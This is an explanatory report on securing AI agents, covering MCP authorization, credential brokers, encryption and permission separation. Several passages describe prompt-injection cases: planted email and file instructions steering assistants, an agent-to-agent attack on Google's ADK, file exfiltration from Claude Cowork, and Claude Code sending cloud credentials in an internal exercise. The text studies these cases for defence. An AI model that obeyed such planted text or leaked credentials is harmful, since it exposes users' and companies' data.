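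The July changes to MCP authorization mostly keep clients from confusing one authorization server with another. A client may deal with dozens of these servers, and an attacker who controls one could trick the client into sending it an authorization code that an honest server had issued. Clients must now compare the issuer named in a response with the one they expected. However, authorization servers only "should" name themselves, and clients can't make the comparison when they don't. The MCP project expects to make naming the issuer compulsory later. Clients also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and considers all of them established OAuth practice.

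Two features of the rules make a stolen token more useful than it needs to be. First, the standard request carries an ordinary bearer token, so a thief can use it without proving possession of a key. The rules limit the damage by recommending short-lived access tokens and requiring single-use refresh tokens for clients that can't keep a secret. Second, when a call needs a permission the token lacks, the client can request a token with broader permissions. Under the July version, the client is supposed to request all the permissions it had before plus the new one. This spares the user repeated prompts, but by the end of a long task the token may cover every step the agent has taken.

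### What deployed servers do

In the 119 OAuth servers they could test in full, Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register an application with any return address | 114 | An approved sign-in can deliver its code to an attacker |
| PKCE is missing or weak | 81 | A thief can redeem an intercepted code |
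| The consent page hides the return address | 72 | The user can't see where the code will go |
| The server accepts altered return addresses | 28 | The code can go somewhere the application never registered |
| A code works more than once | 6 | A thief can redeem a used code |

Together, these flaws can give an attacker access to whatever a victim has connected. An attacker who registers an application with their own return address still needs the victim to approve it, but a consent page that hides the address removes the best clue that something is wrong. The remedies are to restrict return addresses, require PKCE at the server, and show users where the code will go.

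The sample probably makes MCP look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let any application register itself. Fewer than half of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised this feature, and they had to drop 316 because of strict company access controls. They also tested before the July version of the specification, which discourages open registration and prefers to identify each application by a web address where the authorization server can read its details. A new specification doesn't update servers already in use, so many of these flaws may well remain.

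Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 MCP servers to see whether they check which agent is calling. They found that 2,846 (46.4%) either had no authorization check or reused an earlier approval for later calls. If a shared server reuses approvals, one employee might connect it to the code host, and a colleague's agent could then use that employee's access without stealing any credentials, because the server treats every caller as the person who signed in.

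The risk from a missing authentication check depends on who can reach the server. Many MCP servers run on one person's computer for that person's use only, and a missing check there exposes little unless another program can connect. Huang and colleagues examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that eight had authentication problems that could let attackers run commands remotely. That share, about 9%, is far smaller than 46.4%, but the problems it counts are much more serious.

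Developers' own bug reports show the same kinds of mistake. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes tools that ran without checking the caller's permission and servers that forwarded tokens without verifying them. It also describes a server that rejected requests because the audience in the token did not match. A developer under pressure to get that server working might be tempted to turn off the audience check.

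Some MCP servers present a single identity to an outside platform for all their users. Once an employee has approved the server, the platform may skip its consent screen next time, even if an attacker's application started the new request. MCP's documentation calls this a confused deputy problem and requires such servers to get the employee's consent for each application before contacting the platform.

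### Links that the company controls

When employees connect platforms one at a time, nobody at the company has a complete list of the connections. Cross-application access gives control of these connections to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work applications. In June 2026 the MCP project declared its version of this approach, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable.

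1. An administrator decides which groups of employees may use which MCP servers.
2. An employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider.
3. The assistant's software asks the identity provider for permission to reach, say, the project tracker on the employee's behalf. If the policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed statement called an ID-JAG.
4. The software takes the ID-JAG to the project tracker's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.

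According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the extension gives a company one record of access decisions across all its connectors and prevents employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude products, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma and others have also added it.

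This arrangement would have helped some companies after the Drift theft, because an administrator with a central list could have seen immediately which employees were exposed. It doesn't narrow the access, because the token's coverage depends on the employee's groups and roles, which are defined for a whole job rather than a single task. A mistake in the central policy also affects everyone in the group at once.

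A platform that accepts a signed statement about a user has to trust whoever issued it. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* says that either the customer's identity provider or Claude may issue the statement. If Claude issues it, the platform relies on Anthropic to vouch for the user. A company that wants its identity provider to be a separate check on Anthropic should therefore have the identity provider issue the statement.

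### NIST's project

Companies can choose from many standards but have little tested advice on combining them. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) described a possible project to fill this gap in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE and SCIM, which is used to create and remove accounts across many systems.

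Much of the paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval. They also ask how to control access to combined records, which is particularly relevant to an agent connected to several platforms. An employee may be allowed to see each of five records but not what they reveal together, and a permission check on each record would miss this.

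The project would cover agents inside companies, where administrators control both the agents and the systems, and would exclude agents from unknown outside sources, at least initially. That is a sensible place to start, but it will be less useful to a shop or bank that has to deal with its customers' agents. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, since a platform may be unable to tell a person from an agent using that person's login.

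The comment period ended on 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI" for "super intelligence"), lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE promises there to release material and take feedback on a rolling basis. The description of Galluzzo's conference session on 10 November still called the project "planned". Nine months after the paper, companies still have no tested design to follow, though they do have a good list of questions.

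Drawing on the comments, NIST's post criticises five habits: sharing credentials, relying on long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and asking people to approve too much. None of these is new, and the post mainly argues that existing standards already address much of the problem. Companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security largely agreed. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Cloudflare, Twilio and others want unique agent identities, limited permissions and very fast cancellation. Several of these companies sell such services, but the thefts described earlier support the same advice.

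NIST is also drafting NISTIR 8587, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, which Booth and colleagues plan to apply in the project. The delegated call above does not address forgery. Short lifetimes, named recipients and key binding all limit what someone can do with a stolen token, but an attacker who obtains the authorization server's signing key can forge new tokens for any user, recipient and scope. Every platform that trusts the server would accept them, so that key needs much stronger protection than any single token.

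### Cancelling access

An application can keep its access after a password reset because the platform checks the refresh token against its record of the grant (the permission the employee gave on the consent screen), not against the password. To end that access, someone has to cancel the grant itself, and several people may be able to do this.

| Who acts | What they can cancel | What may keep working |
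|---|---|---|
| The employee | Their own grant, in the platform's list of connected applications | Colleagues' grants to the same application |
| The company's administrator | The application's access for the whole company | Grants to personal accounts |
| The assistant's vendor | The tokens it holds | API keys that the employee stored elsewhere |
| The platform | Every token for an application | Keys the thief found in the data |
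| The identity provider | Permission to obtain new tokens | Access tokens already issued |

Even when the right person cancels a token, the cancellation may not take effect immediately. Some platforms look up each token when it arrives and reject a cancelled one at once. Others check only the signature and expiry date, which is faster and keeps working if the authorization server is down, but a cancelled token remains valid until it expires. With one-hour tokens, the delay can be almost an hour. An agent can do a lot in that time, which is a strong argument for five-minute tokens or for a lookup before any irreversible action.

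RFC 8693, the standard for OAuth token exchange, doesn't require that cancelling a token also cancel the tokens made from it, so each company has to decide whether that happens. If the office assistant has passed a narrower token to the billing agent, the billing agent may still be able to use it for a while after the assistant's grant is cancelled. An administrator dealing with a theft needs to know which agents received tokens, and this is much easier to find out if the log records both the user and the agent.

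### A valid caller with a bad instruction

Suppose the company has done all of this well, but the model follows an instruction planted in a stranger's email to look up another customer's order. The assistant's software exchanges its token for one that covers reading orders and names the customer database as the recipient, then signs the request with the right key. The database accepts the request because the agent, the employee and the action all pass its checks.

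None of the three sets in the formula for $P$ depends on the text that led to the call, so an injected request succeeds if it falls within their overlap and fails otherwise. Authentication therefore can't prevent an injection, but smaller sets reduce what an attacker can gain. A token limited to a single customer's record would have blocked this lookup, provided that ordinary software chose the customer from something the employee had said. If the model chooses the customer, the planted text can influence which token the assistant requests.

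Requests for more permission have the same weakness. An injected instruction could cause the agent to make a call that needs a token with broader permissions, and the employee would see the platform's genuine consent screen in the middle of a task they had started. NIST compares frequent agent prompts to attacks in which criminals send sign-in notifications until a tired user accepts one. It also warns that someone could ask for a password through an MCP feature that lets software request more information from the user during a task. The MCP rules advise against using this feature for sensitive information.

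Recording both identities at least helps after an attack, because an investigator who sees the assistant listed in the log knows to check what the assistant had been reading. If the log listed only the employee, the investigator could assume that the employee had looked up the order.

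## Encryption and keeping secrets away from the model

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects an agent's messages and credentials from people who intercept or copy them, but it doesn't affect what the model does with text it can read. To stop an agent from giving away its credentials, a company has to keep them where the agent can't read them and have separate software use them.

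### Data on the network

When the assistant's software contacts the customer database, the connection normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects ordinary web browsing. The database's server presents a certificate showing which name it controls, and the two ends agree on a temporary key. Someone listening on the office wifi sees only scrambled data and can't change it unnoticed. This also protects the bearer token that the software sends with every request.

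TLS gives no protection against whoever is at the other end of the connection. A malicious MCP server can have a valid certificate and still receives everything the assistant sends it.

Ordinary TLS identifies only the server. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for all calls between agents and from agents to services. According to *AI Identity*, two programs with SPIFFE identities can set up a mutual TLS connection without first sharing a secret. Mutual TLS stops an impostor from posing as the company's billing agent, but the real billing agent can still pass on an instruction it read in a stranger's invoice.

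### Stored data and tokens

Encryption at rest protects tokens stored on a disk if a thief copies a backup or steals a switched-off laptop, provided the key is stored somewhere else. If the key is in the same folder as the encrypted tokens, the thief can decrypt them.

Companies often store credentials in a secrets vault, a service that encrypts them and releases them only to programs it recognises. A program then needs somewhere to keep its password for the vault. Version 1.21 of HashiCorp Vault, a widely used product, accepts a SPIFFE identity instead, so the program doesn't need to store a password.

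A vault doesn't stop an attacker who takes over a program it trusts, because it will decrypt the token for that program. If that program is the agent itself, a planted instruction may be enough to take it over. Some vaults avoid this by never giving the token to the agent's code, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field. But the survey finds that agent software still handles secrets in improvised ways, with no standard practice.

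### Signed tool definitions and messages

A digital signature shows whether somebody has altered a text. Suppose a publisher writes a tool description $d$. The publisher computes a signature from $d$ and a private key, and the host application checks it with the matching public key:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, d) \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, d, s) = \text{true or false}$$

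If anyone changes a single character of $d$, the check fails. This stops an attacker who breaks into the site that distributes the tool but doesn't have the publisher's private key.

Signing a tool description $d$ doesn't stop a dishonest publisher, because the signature check doesn't establish whether $d$ is honest. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker ran the malicious server and could have signed both the harmless description and the harmful one. The host could instead require a signature from an independent reviewer.

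The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers could alter, forge or replay messages between agents. They recommend signatures on authorised commands and integrity checks on task definitions. A signature alone doesn't prevent replay. If the office assistant signs a message telling the billing agent to refund a customer, an attacker who captures the message can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. The agencies also recommend a freshness check, which could use a timestamp or a number that works only once.

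*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has agents sign every request they send to another organisation. Each agent's identifier is derived from its public key, and the receiving organisation refuses unsigned requests before any of its own agents run. The tests used a simulation that ran as a single program, so no signature crossed a network, and the design doesn't cover replacing old keys. Both gaps would matter a good deal in practice.

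Signatures also have no effect once the text reaches the model, which receives signed and unsigned text in the same sequence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, describes a proposal to address this problem by cryptographically tying each of an agent's capabilities to the context that issued it. The proposal also includes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every later agent. Software can enforce these ties before and after the model runs, but not inside the model's context.

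### Why encryption does not stop injection

The table follows a stranger's malicious email to the office assistant.

| Stage | Protection | Who can read the email |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's mail server to the company's mail provider | Usually TLS | The two servers |
| Storage at the provider | Encryption at rest | The provider's software |
| Provider to the assistant's software | TLS | The two ends |
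| The model's context | None | The model |

Even when every layer of encryption works correctly, a planted instruction arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. TLS protects it from being altered in transit. The last row has no protection because the assistant must be able to read a message to answer it.

Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for this purpose. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by the company Zama that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word. Even if it were cheap, it wouldn't prevent injection. The computation gives the same answer as it would on readable text, so a model that obeys a planted instruction would still obey it, and the company running the model wouldn't be able to see that it had.

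### A credential broker on the office assistant

The model doesn't need to see a key, but an agent that can run commands can often read one from a file or an environment variable. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue that this arrangement fails because the agent can both use and reveal the same credential. A credential broker lets the agent use a credential without being able to reveal it. The broker is a small program that holds the keys and runs where the agent can't read its files or memory.

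For the late order, the process might run like this:

1. An administrator stores the database key in the broker and writes a rule that the assistant may read single orders, up to 30 an hour.
2. The employee asks about the order, and the model emits a tool call containing an order number and no key.
3. The harness passes the call to the broker.
4. The broker checks the destination, the action and the number of recent requests against the rule, and refuses anything the rule doesn't allow.
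5. The broker attaches the key and sends the request to the database over TLS.
6. The database returns the order. The broker passes the order to the harness, logs the request and keeps the key.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, a broker in its own container beside each agent holds all the keys, including the one for the model itself. The broker limits the frequency, size and destinations of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but doesn't get the keys.

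CapSeal, designed by Jin and colleagues, gives the agent permission for a narrow action, similar to the capability Hardy proposed in 1988. The broker requires web requests to follow a fixed format, runs remote login commands itself, and ties each permission to one session so that nobody can reuse it later. Jin and colleagues built a prototype and set out a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse, so the claim that it resists attack still relies more on argument than on measurement.

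*Agent Authenticator* (2026) adapts passkeys, which are sign-in keys that a person's phone or computer holds and uses only with the site they were created for. An agent's keys would stay in hardware, and trusted software would choose which service to use them with, so planted text couldn't make the agent sign in to a fake site. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do and could approve individual actions from another device. Project Navi (2026), a company that answered NIST's call for comments on agent identity, proposed a design for coding agents that has three parts: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out approved work.

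The basic argument for a broker needs little testing, because an agent can't reveal a key it never had. In Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, the agent ran a command and published the secrets it found. If a broker had held every key, the command would have found none. A broker would also have helped the coding assistant that read whole configuration files, but only if the developers had removed the keys from those files.

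A broker doesn't stop an attacker from misusing an action it permits. Like the database's own permission checks, its rule doesn't depend on the text that prompted a request, so the broker would attach the key to a lookup that a stranger's email caused. If the assistant may also send mail to any address, the broker will send the order to the stranger.

The broker's limits still reduce the loss. If the database holds 5,000 orders, a misdirected assistant limited to 30 an hour would need about a week to read them all, whereas a thief with the raw key might export them in minutes. The company can also switch the assistant off at the broker without replacing the key. Binding the token to a key would stop a thief from using a copy elsewhere, but it wouldn't slow down a misdirected assistant.

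A broker also protects only the keys it holds. In the cases described earlier, many of the credentials were in the data itself: keys pasted into Salesforce support cases, API keys in a Google Drive and a database password in Slack messages. A broker would return those records with the credentials included, unless it also scanned the results for secrets. Because it holds every key, a broker is also a valuable target, so it needs to be simple enough to check thoroughly, with no language model making its decisions.

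### Assistants and end-to-end encrypted messages

In end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts each message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. The messaging company passes along data it can't read. Knodel and colleagues stress that an outsider shouldn't be able to learn even whether a message contains a particular word. A summary of the message therefore needs the same protection as the message.

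An assistant that reads messages in an encrypted messaging app becomes, in effect, another endpoint where the text exists in readable form. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects a message only until the recipient's device decrypts it. Nor does it stop a friend from showing your messages to someone else, but Knodel and colleagues point out that the friend would have to choose to do that, while a device can send copies automatically without its owner noticing.

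In November, Whittaker (2026), president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, argued against such assistants in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*. Whittaker objects to new features in Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini that read a phone's screen. Once an assistant has captured a message, Signal can't control where it is stored or who can use it. This affects everyone in the conversation, including people who have never used the assistant.

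Signal now blocks screenshots on Apple's iOS 27, and blocks screen capture on Android when it detects an assistant attempting one. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, notes that the protection is on by default. This matters because one participant's unprotected phone can expose the whole conversation. Whittaker admits that the protection is incomplete. It doesn't stop an agent from reading files on the device, Signal couldn't offer it on Apple's Mac computers, and users who want to take screenshots have to turn it off. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers exclude their apps from AI access and to document how their agents work.

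Whittaker has also linked this to prompt injection, saying that to defeat Signal's encryption, "all you have to do is hijack this context window", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026). This is true if an attacker can misdirect the assistant and has a way to get data out. But the encryption still hides messages from network eavesdroppers and from Signal itself, so The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* goes too far when it summarizes Whittaker's argument as the claim that an agent reading the messages makes encryption irrelevant to privacy.

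### Processing on the device

One option is to run the model on the user's own phone. Knodel and colleagues recommend this wherever possible and consider it fully compatible with end-to-end encryption, because no outsider receives the message or anything derived from it. When the model runs elsewhere, they would require that no third party can see or use the content and that the service uses it only to answer that user's requests. They also want assistants in encrypted apps to stay off until users turn them on, and they rule out training shared models on encrypted messages.

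Phones can run only fairly small models. When Knodel and colleagues examined Apple's system, its main on-device model had about three billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and harder requests went to Apple's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists tool use by agents among the most demanding tasks, which now run on Google's cloud. The argument for running models on the device is therefore weakest for agents, the systems that concern Signal most.

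Local processing doesn't fully answer Signal's complaint either. If the assistant stores what it reads, a message that Signal deletes after a day could remain in that store. A local model can also follow an instruction in a message, and if it has a tool that sends data out, it can send the text off the phone.

### Confidential computing

The other approach is confidential computing, which runs the model in a protected area of the server's hardware, designed to keep out even the server's owner. The phone first asks the hardware for an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. If the phone trusts that program, it encrypts the request so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The hardware decrypts the request there, runs the model and encrypts the answer. This is meant to stop a curious employee or an intruder in the data centre from reading the request or the answer.

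Knodel and colleagues call confidential computing a substantial improvement over ordinary servers but don't accept it as equivalent to end-to-end encryption. Widely used encryption has survived decades of scrutiny, while researchers keep finding practical attacks on confidential computing hardware, and nobody knows how to fully prevent some of them. Apple partly agrees, since it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses, publishes its software for outsiders to inspect, and requires attestation backed by at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data.

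Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, to summarise WhatsApp messages. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in it. Eight were severe enough to let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees, according to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists one problem as the lack of a freshness guarantee in attestations, the same weakness that allows messages between agents to be replayed. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all of the problems before release. The audit is a good argument for outside review and a reason to be cautious about smaller companies that offer confidential computing without paying for 12 weeks of expert testing.

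Whittaker objects to confidential computing mainly because it leaves operating system companies to decide how much privacy users get, and less because of any flaws. Apple's description supports this point by presenting Apple's "complete control" over the software as a protection. Publishing the software lets researchers notice a change for the worse, but it gives Signal no way to refuse to take part.

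When an agent is connected to several platforms, the hardware's protected area covers only part of the path its data takes. Knodel and colleagues note that such hardware generally can't make internet requests, because its security depends on isolation. Other software therefore has to carry the agent's requests to mail, files and databases, and each platform reads what it receives. The hardware also doesn't stop the model from following a planted instruction to email a private message to a stranger.

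## Separating permissions and containing a compromise

A company that expects an attacker to take over its agent eventually can divide the agent's access so that the attacker gets only part of it. Security engineers call this segmentation. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a research survey, argues that prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory often share an underlying cause, a lack of separation between things like user requests, tools and outside text.

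### Five ways to divide an agent's access

| Divide by | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | One agent handles mail and another handles the customer database | Each agent can misuse its own platform |
| Reading and writing | The agent can look up customer records but not change them | The agent can leak what it reads |
| Task and time | The agent can open one order for five minutes | Stored memory can carry an instruction into the next task |
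| Execution environment | The agent's commands run in a container that holds no keys | The agent can damage anything inside the container |
| Network destination | The agent's software can connect only to listed addresses | Data can leave through a listed address |

The easiest way to divide permissions is often to separate reading from writing, because many platforms already offer read-only access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live records. However, a tool that only reads can still leak data. For example, one that fetches web pages can send data out in the address it requests.

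Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, divides permissions by time. Each session gets its own token, which has reduced permissions and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. Memory weakens this division, and Anthropic reports that a growing share of the information its agents use carries over from earlier sessions.

### The office assistant as three agents

The single-agent office assistant had 16 routes by which a stranger's text could lead to the theft of private data. Suppose the company replaces it with three agents that can't pass anything to each other.

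| Agent | Sources of untrusted text | Private stores | Ways out | Routes for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code host | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Files and customer database | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Separating permissions reduces the routes for leaking data from 16 to 2. A stranger's email can still make the mail agent forward the employee's correspondence, and a public issue can still make the code agent publish private code, but neither agent can reach the customer records. If each agent can write to its own platforms, the routes for tampering also fall, from 8 to 2.

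One likely mistake is to assume that outsiders can't share documents into the file store. If they can, the third agent still has 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 routes for theft, although a stranger's document could now prompt it to alter files or customer records. The zero in the last row depends on the agent having no way to send data out. If the application loads outside images that appear in the agent's answers, the count becomes 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

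No agent can then do a job that needs permissions held by different agents. None of them can send the contract to the address in Anna's message, for example. When a customer emails about a late order, the mail agent can read the question, but only the database agent can look up the order. The employee has to give the order number to the database agent and bring the answer back to the mail agent, which can send the reply. Someone who handles such questions all day loses much of the benefit of having an assistant.

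It also means the employee carries information between the agents. Copying an order number is fairly safe, but an employee in a hurry may paste the whole email into the database agent, including any planted instructions, and then paste the agent's answer into a reply without noticing that it contains another customer's details.

### When the agents can send each other messages

Letting the agents exchange messages can recover the lost jobs, but it can also restore the routes for theft. If the mail agent can send any request to the database agent and receive any answer, the two have the same exposure as one agent with three private stores. That makes 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 routes, or 4 including the code agent's own. If the code agent can also exchange messages freely with them, the count returns to 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, even though the three agents still have separate permissions.

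Google had a similar problem in the public repository for its Agent Development Kit for Python, which developers use to build agents. One agent there responded to issues and pull requests from anybody. Another had authority over the code and worked only for trusted maintainers. The security company Pillar Security found that a stranger could plant text that made the public agent call the maintainers' agent, as Cyber Security News reported in August 2026. The OECD's incident record, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), adds that attackers could have obtained credentials and tampered with pull requests. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and fixed the flaws.

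Anthropic warns of a related risk when a main agent sends a helper to read untrusted material. The helper can protect the main agent by returning a few facts instead of the raw text. But if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than it would trust a web page, it will also give more weight to any malicious instruction that remains in the report.

Restricting what agents can send each other is safer than letting them converse freely. For the late order, ordinary software could accept only an order number from the mail agent, check that the order belongs to the person who wrote the email, and return only the delivery date. An attacker could supply a wrong number but couldn't pass on an instruction.

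In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a looser version of this on an open-source agent platform. They divided a mail assistant into a reader, which sees the emails but can only store a summary, and an actor, which can send mail but sees only the summary. They replayed 649 attacks that had worked against a single agent running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
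|---|---|
| One agent, with its summary in fixed fields | 92 |
| Two agents, with a free-text summary | 2 |
| Two agents, with a summary in fixed fields | 0 |

Dividing the agent clearly caused most of the fall in successful attacks. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because an attack that worked once may fail the next time even without a defence. Nobody designed the attacks to survive a summary, either. The test also provides little evidence about usefulness, because the assistant's job was to summarise email, and an actor that never sent anything would have scored perfectly.

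In Cheng and Tsao's full design, 63.7% of the reader's summaries still contained some of the planted content, but none of it led the actor to send an unauthorised email. The leak rate suggests that this result depends on the actor not recognising the fragments as instructions, so an attacker who wrote for the summary format might succeed. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) also distinguishes between deceiving one agent and causing a system action, and its tests include attackers who hold the secret that signs the agents' messages.

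*Twin Agent* (2026) uses one agent to explore untrusted material and a second to take actions, and the first may send the second only short hints. Raising the limit on the hints makes the system more useful but less secure, so a company can choose its own balance. The design has no formal security guarantee, and because the hints are free text, they could still carry injected instructions.

### The sandbox in Claude Code

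A sandbox is a restricted area in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. Claude Code at first relied on its user for protection instead. It could read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention as the requests mounted up.

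Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox the company added in 2025. The operating system enforces two limits on the commands Claude runs and any programs they start. These commands and programs can change files only in the current project folder, and they can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that allows approved addresses and asks the user about new ones. Both limits are needed because a misdirected agent with open network access could send out a key it had found, and one with free access to files could change the system settings that confine it.

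With the sandbox, permission requests fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. This measures convenience, and Anthropic published no matching figure for attacks stopped. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation describes the sandbox as covering only the tool that runs commands, so an MCP server running as a separate program needs its own restrictions. The default rules let commands read files outside the project folder, so the network limit has to prevent them from sending out a stored key.

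Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code keeps the credentials for the code host outside the sandbox. A proxy acts as a credential broker, attaching the real token only after it checks that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within the project).

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why limits outside the model matter. An employee tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine setup but included sending out stored cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, training a model to put the user's wishes first did not guard against them. Anthropic concludes that only blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the theft.

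The same article describes how files could be stolen even though the boundary worked as designed. Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, and can access only the folder its user chooses. The network rules had to allow Anthropic's service because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a planted file could make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowed list.

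Anthropic fixed this by having the proxy accept only requests that carry the session's own token. Putting an address on an allowlist permits every action available at that address, and many services let anyone open an account and store files. If a company lets its agent reach a file-sharing site, the agent can therefore upload files to any account there, including a stranger's, unless the account is also checked.

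### Site limits in Chrome

An AI agent may run in the same browser where its user is signed in to a bank, a mailbox and an employer's systems. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes Google's plan for limiting which of these sites the agent can use. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that has no access to web content decides which sites the task needs.

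Suppose a user wants the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site would go on the list of sites the agent can read, and the grocery shop on the list of sites where it can act. An instruction planted in the recipe couldn't make the agent open the user's mailbox, because the mailbox is on neither list. Chrome also hides embedded content, such as advertisements, that comes from irrelevant sites, and it stops the model from making up web addresses that could send private data out. The agent is meant to ask the user before making purchases or sending messages.

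Google first released a simpler version that kept only the list of sites the agent may act on. Parker explains that Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them.

Even the full design can't separate content and functions that share a site. A shop's customer reviews come from the same address as its checkout page. A webmail site combines strangers' text, private correspondence and a way to send data out, so if a task needs webmail, an attacker could steal data using only sites on the permitted list.

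### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode targets the last step of a theft, when the data leaves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company introduced it as an option for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off ChatGPT's agent mode, long research tasks and file downloads. Browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so page requests never leave OpenAI's network. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

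OpenAI's Lockdown Mode tries to reduce the number of ways out for data to zero, which would also reduce the total number of routes to zero. The help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the mode's limits. A planted instruction can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. The mode doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a personal user can switch it off for a single chat.

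The largest exception is for companies, whose administrators can keep connected apps available in the workspaces they manage. OpenAI leaves the administrator to judge each app's risk, but advises against allowing any action that changes or posts something where an outsider might see the result. For the office assistant, that would rule out posting on the public code host but might permit saving a note in the internal file store. Allowing the assistant to send mail to any address would let data leave by a route the mode was meant to close.

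In November 2026, Check Point researchers reported a way to bypass the mode through a flaw in the application surrounding the model, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

Neither Google nor OpenAI published an attack success rate with these descriptions, so the case for both designs rests on how they work. That case is fairly good for a feature that is switched off altogether, but weaker for a component that has to determine which sites are relevant.

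### A shared environment on Google's platform

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer service chatbots, including some for banks and health services. *Rogue Agent*, published by the security company Varonis in July 2026, describes a flaw in how Google ran custom code for these chatbots. Companies could add their own code to a chatbot, and Google ran the code for all the chatbots in a company's project in one shared environment. Somebody with permission to edit a single chatbot could take over that environment and, through it, every other chatbot in the project that used custom code.

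The attacker could then read conversations as they happened and make a chatbot ask customers for their passwords. An administrator could grant the edit permission for a single chatbot, and would reasonably have thought it was narrow. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the flaw didn't involve the model, so training the model against injection wouldn't have helped.

The network perimeter that some customers had set up to keep their data inside Google's cloud also failed, because the shared environment was outside it and could connect to the open internet.

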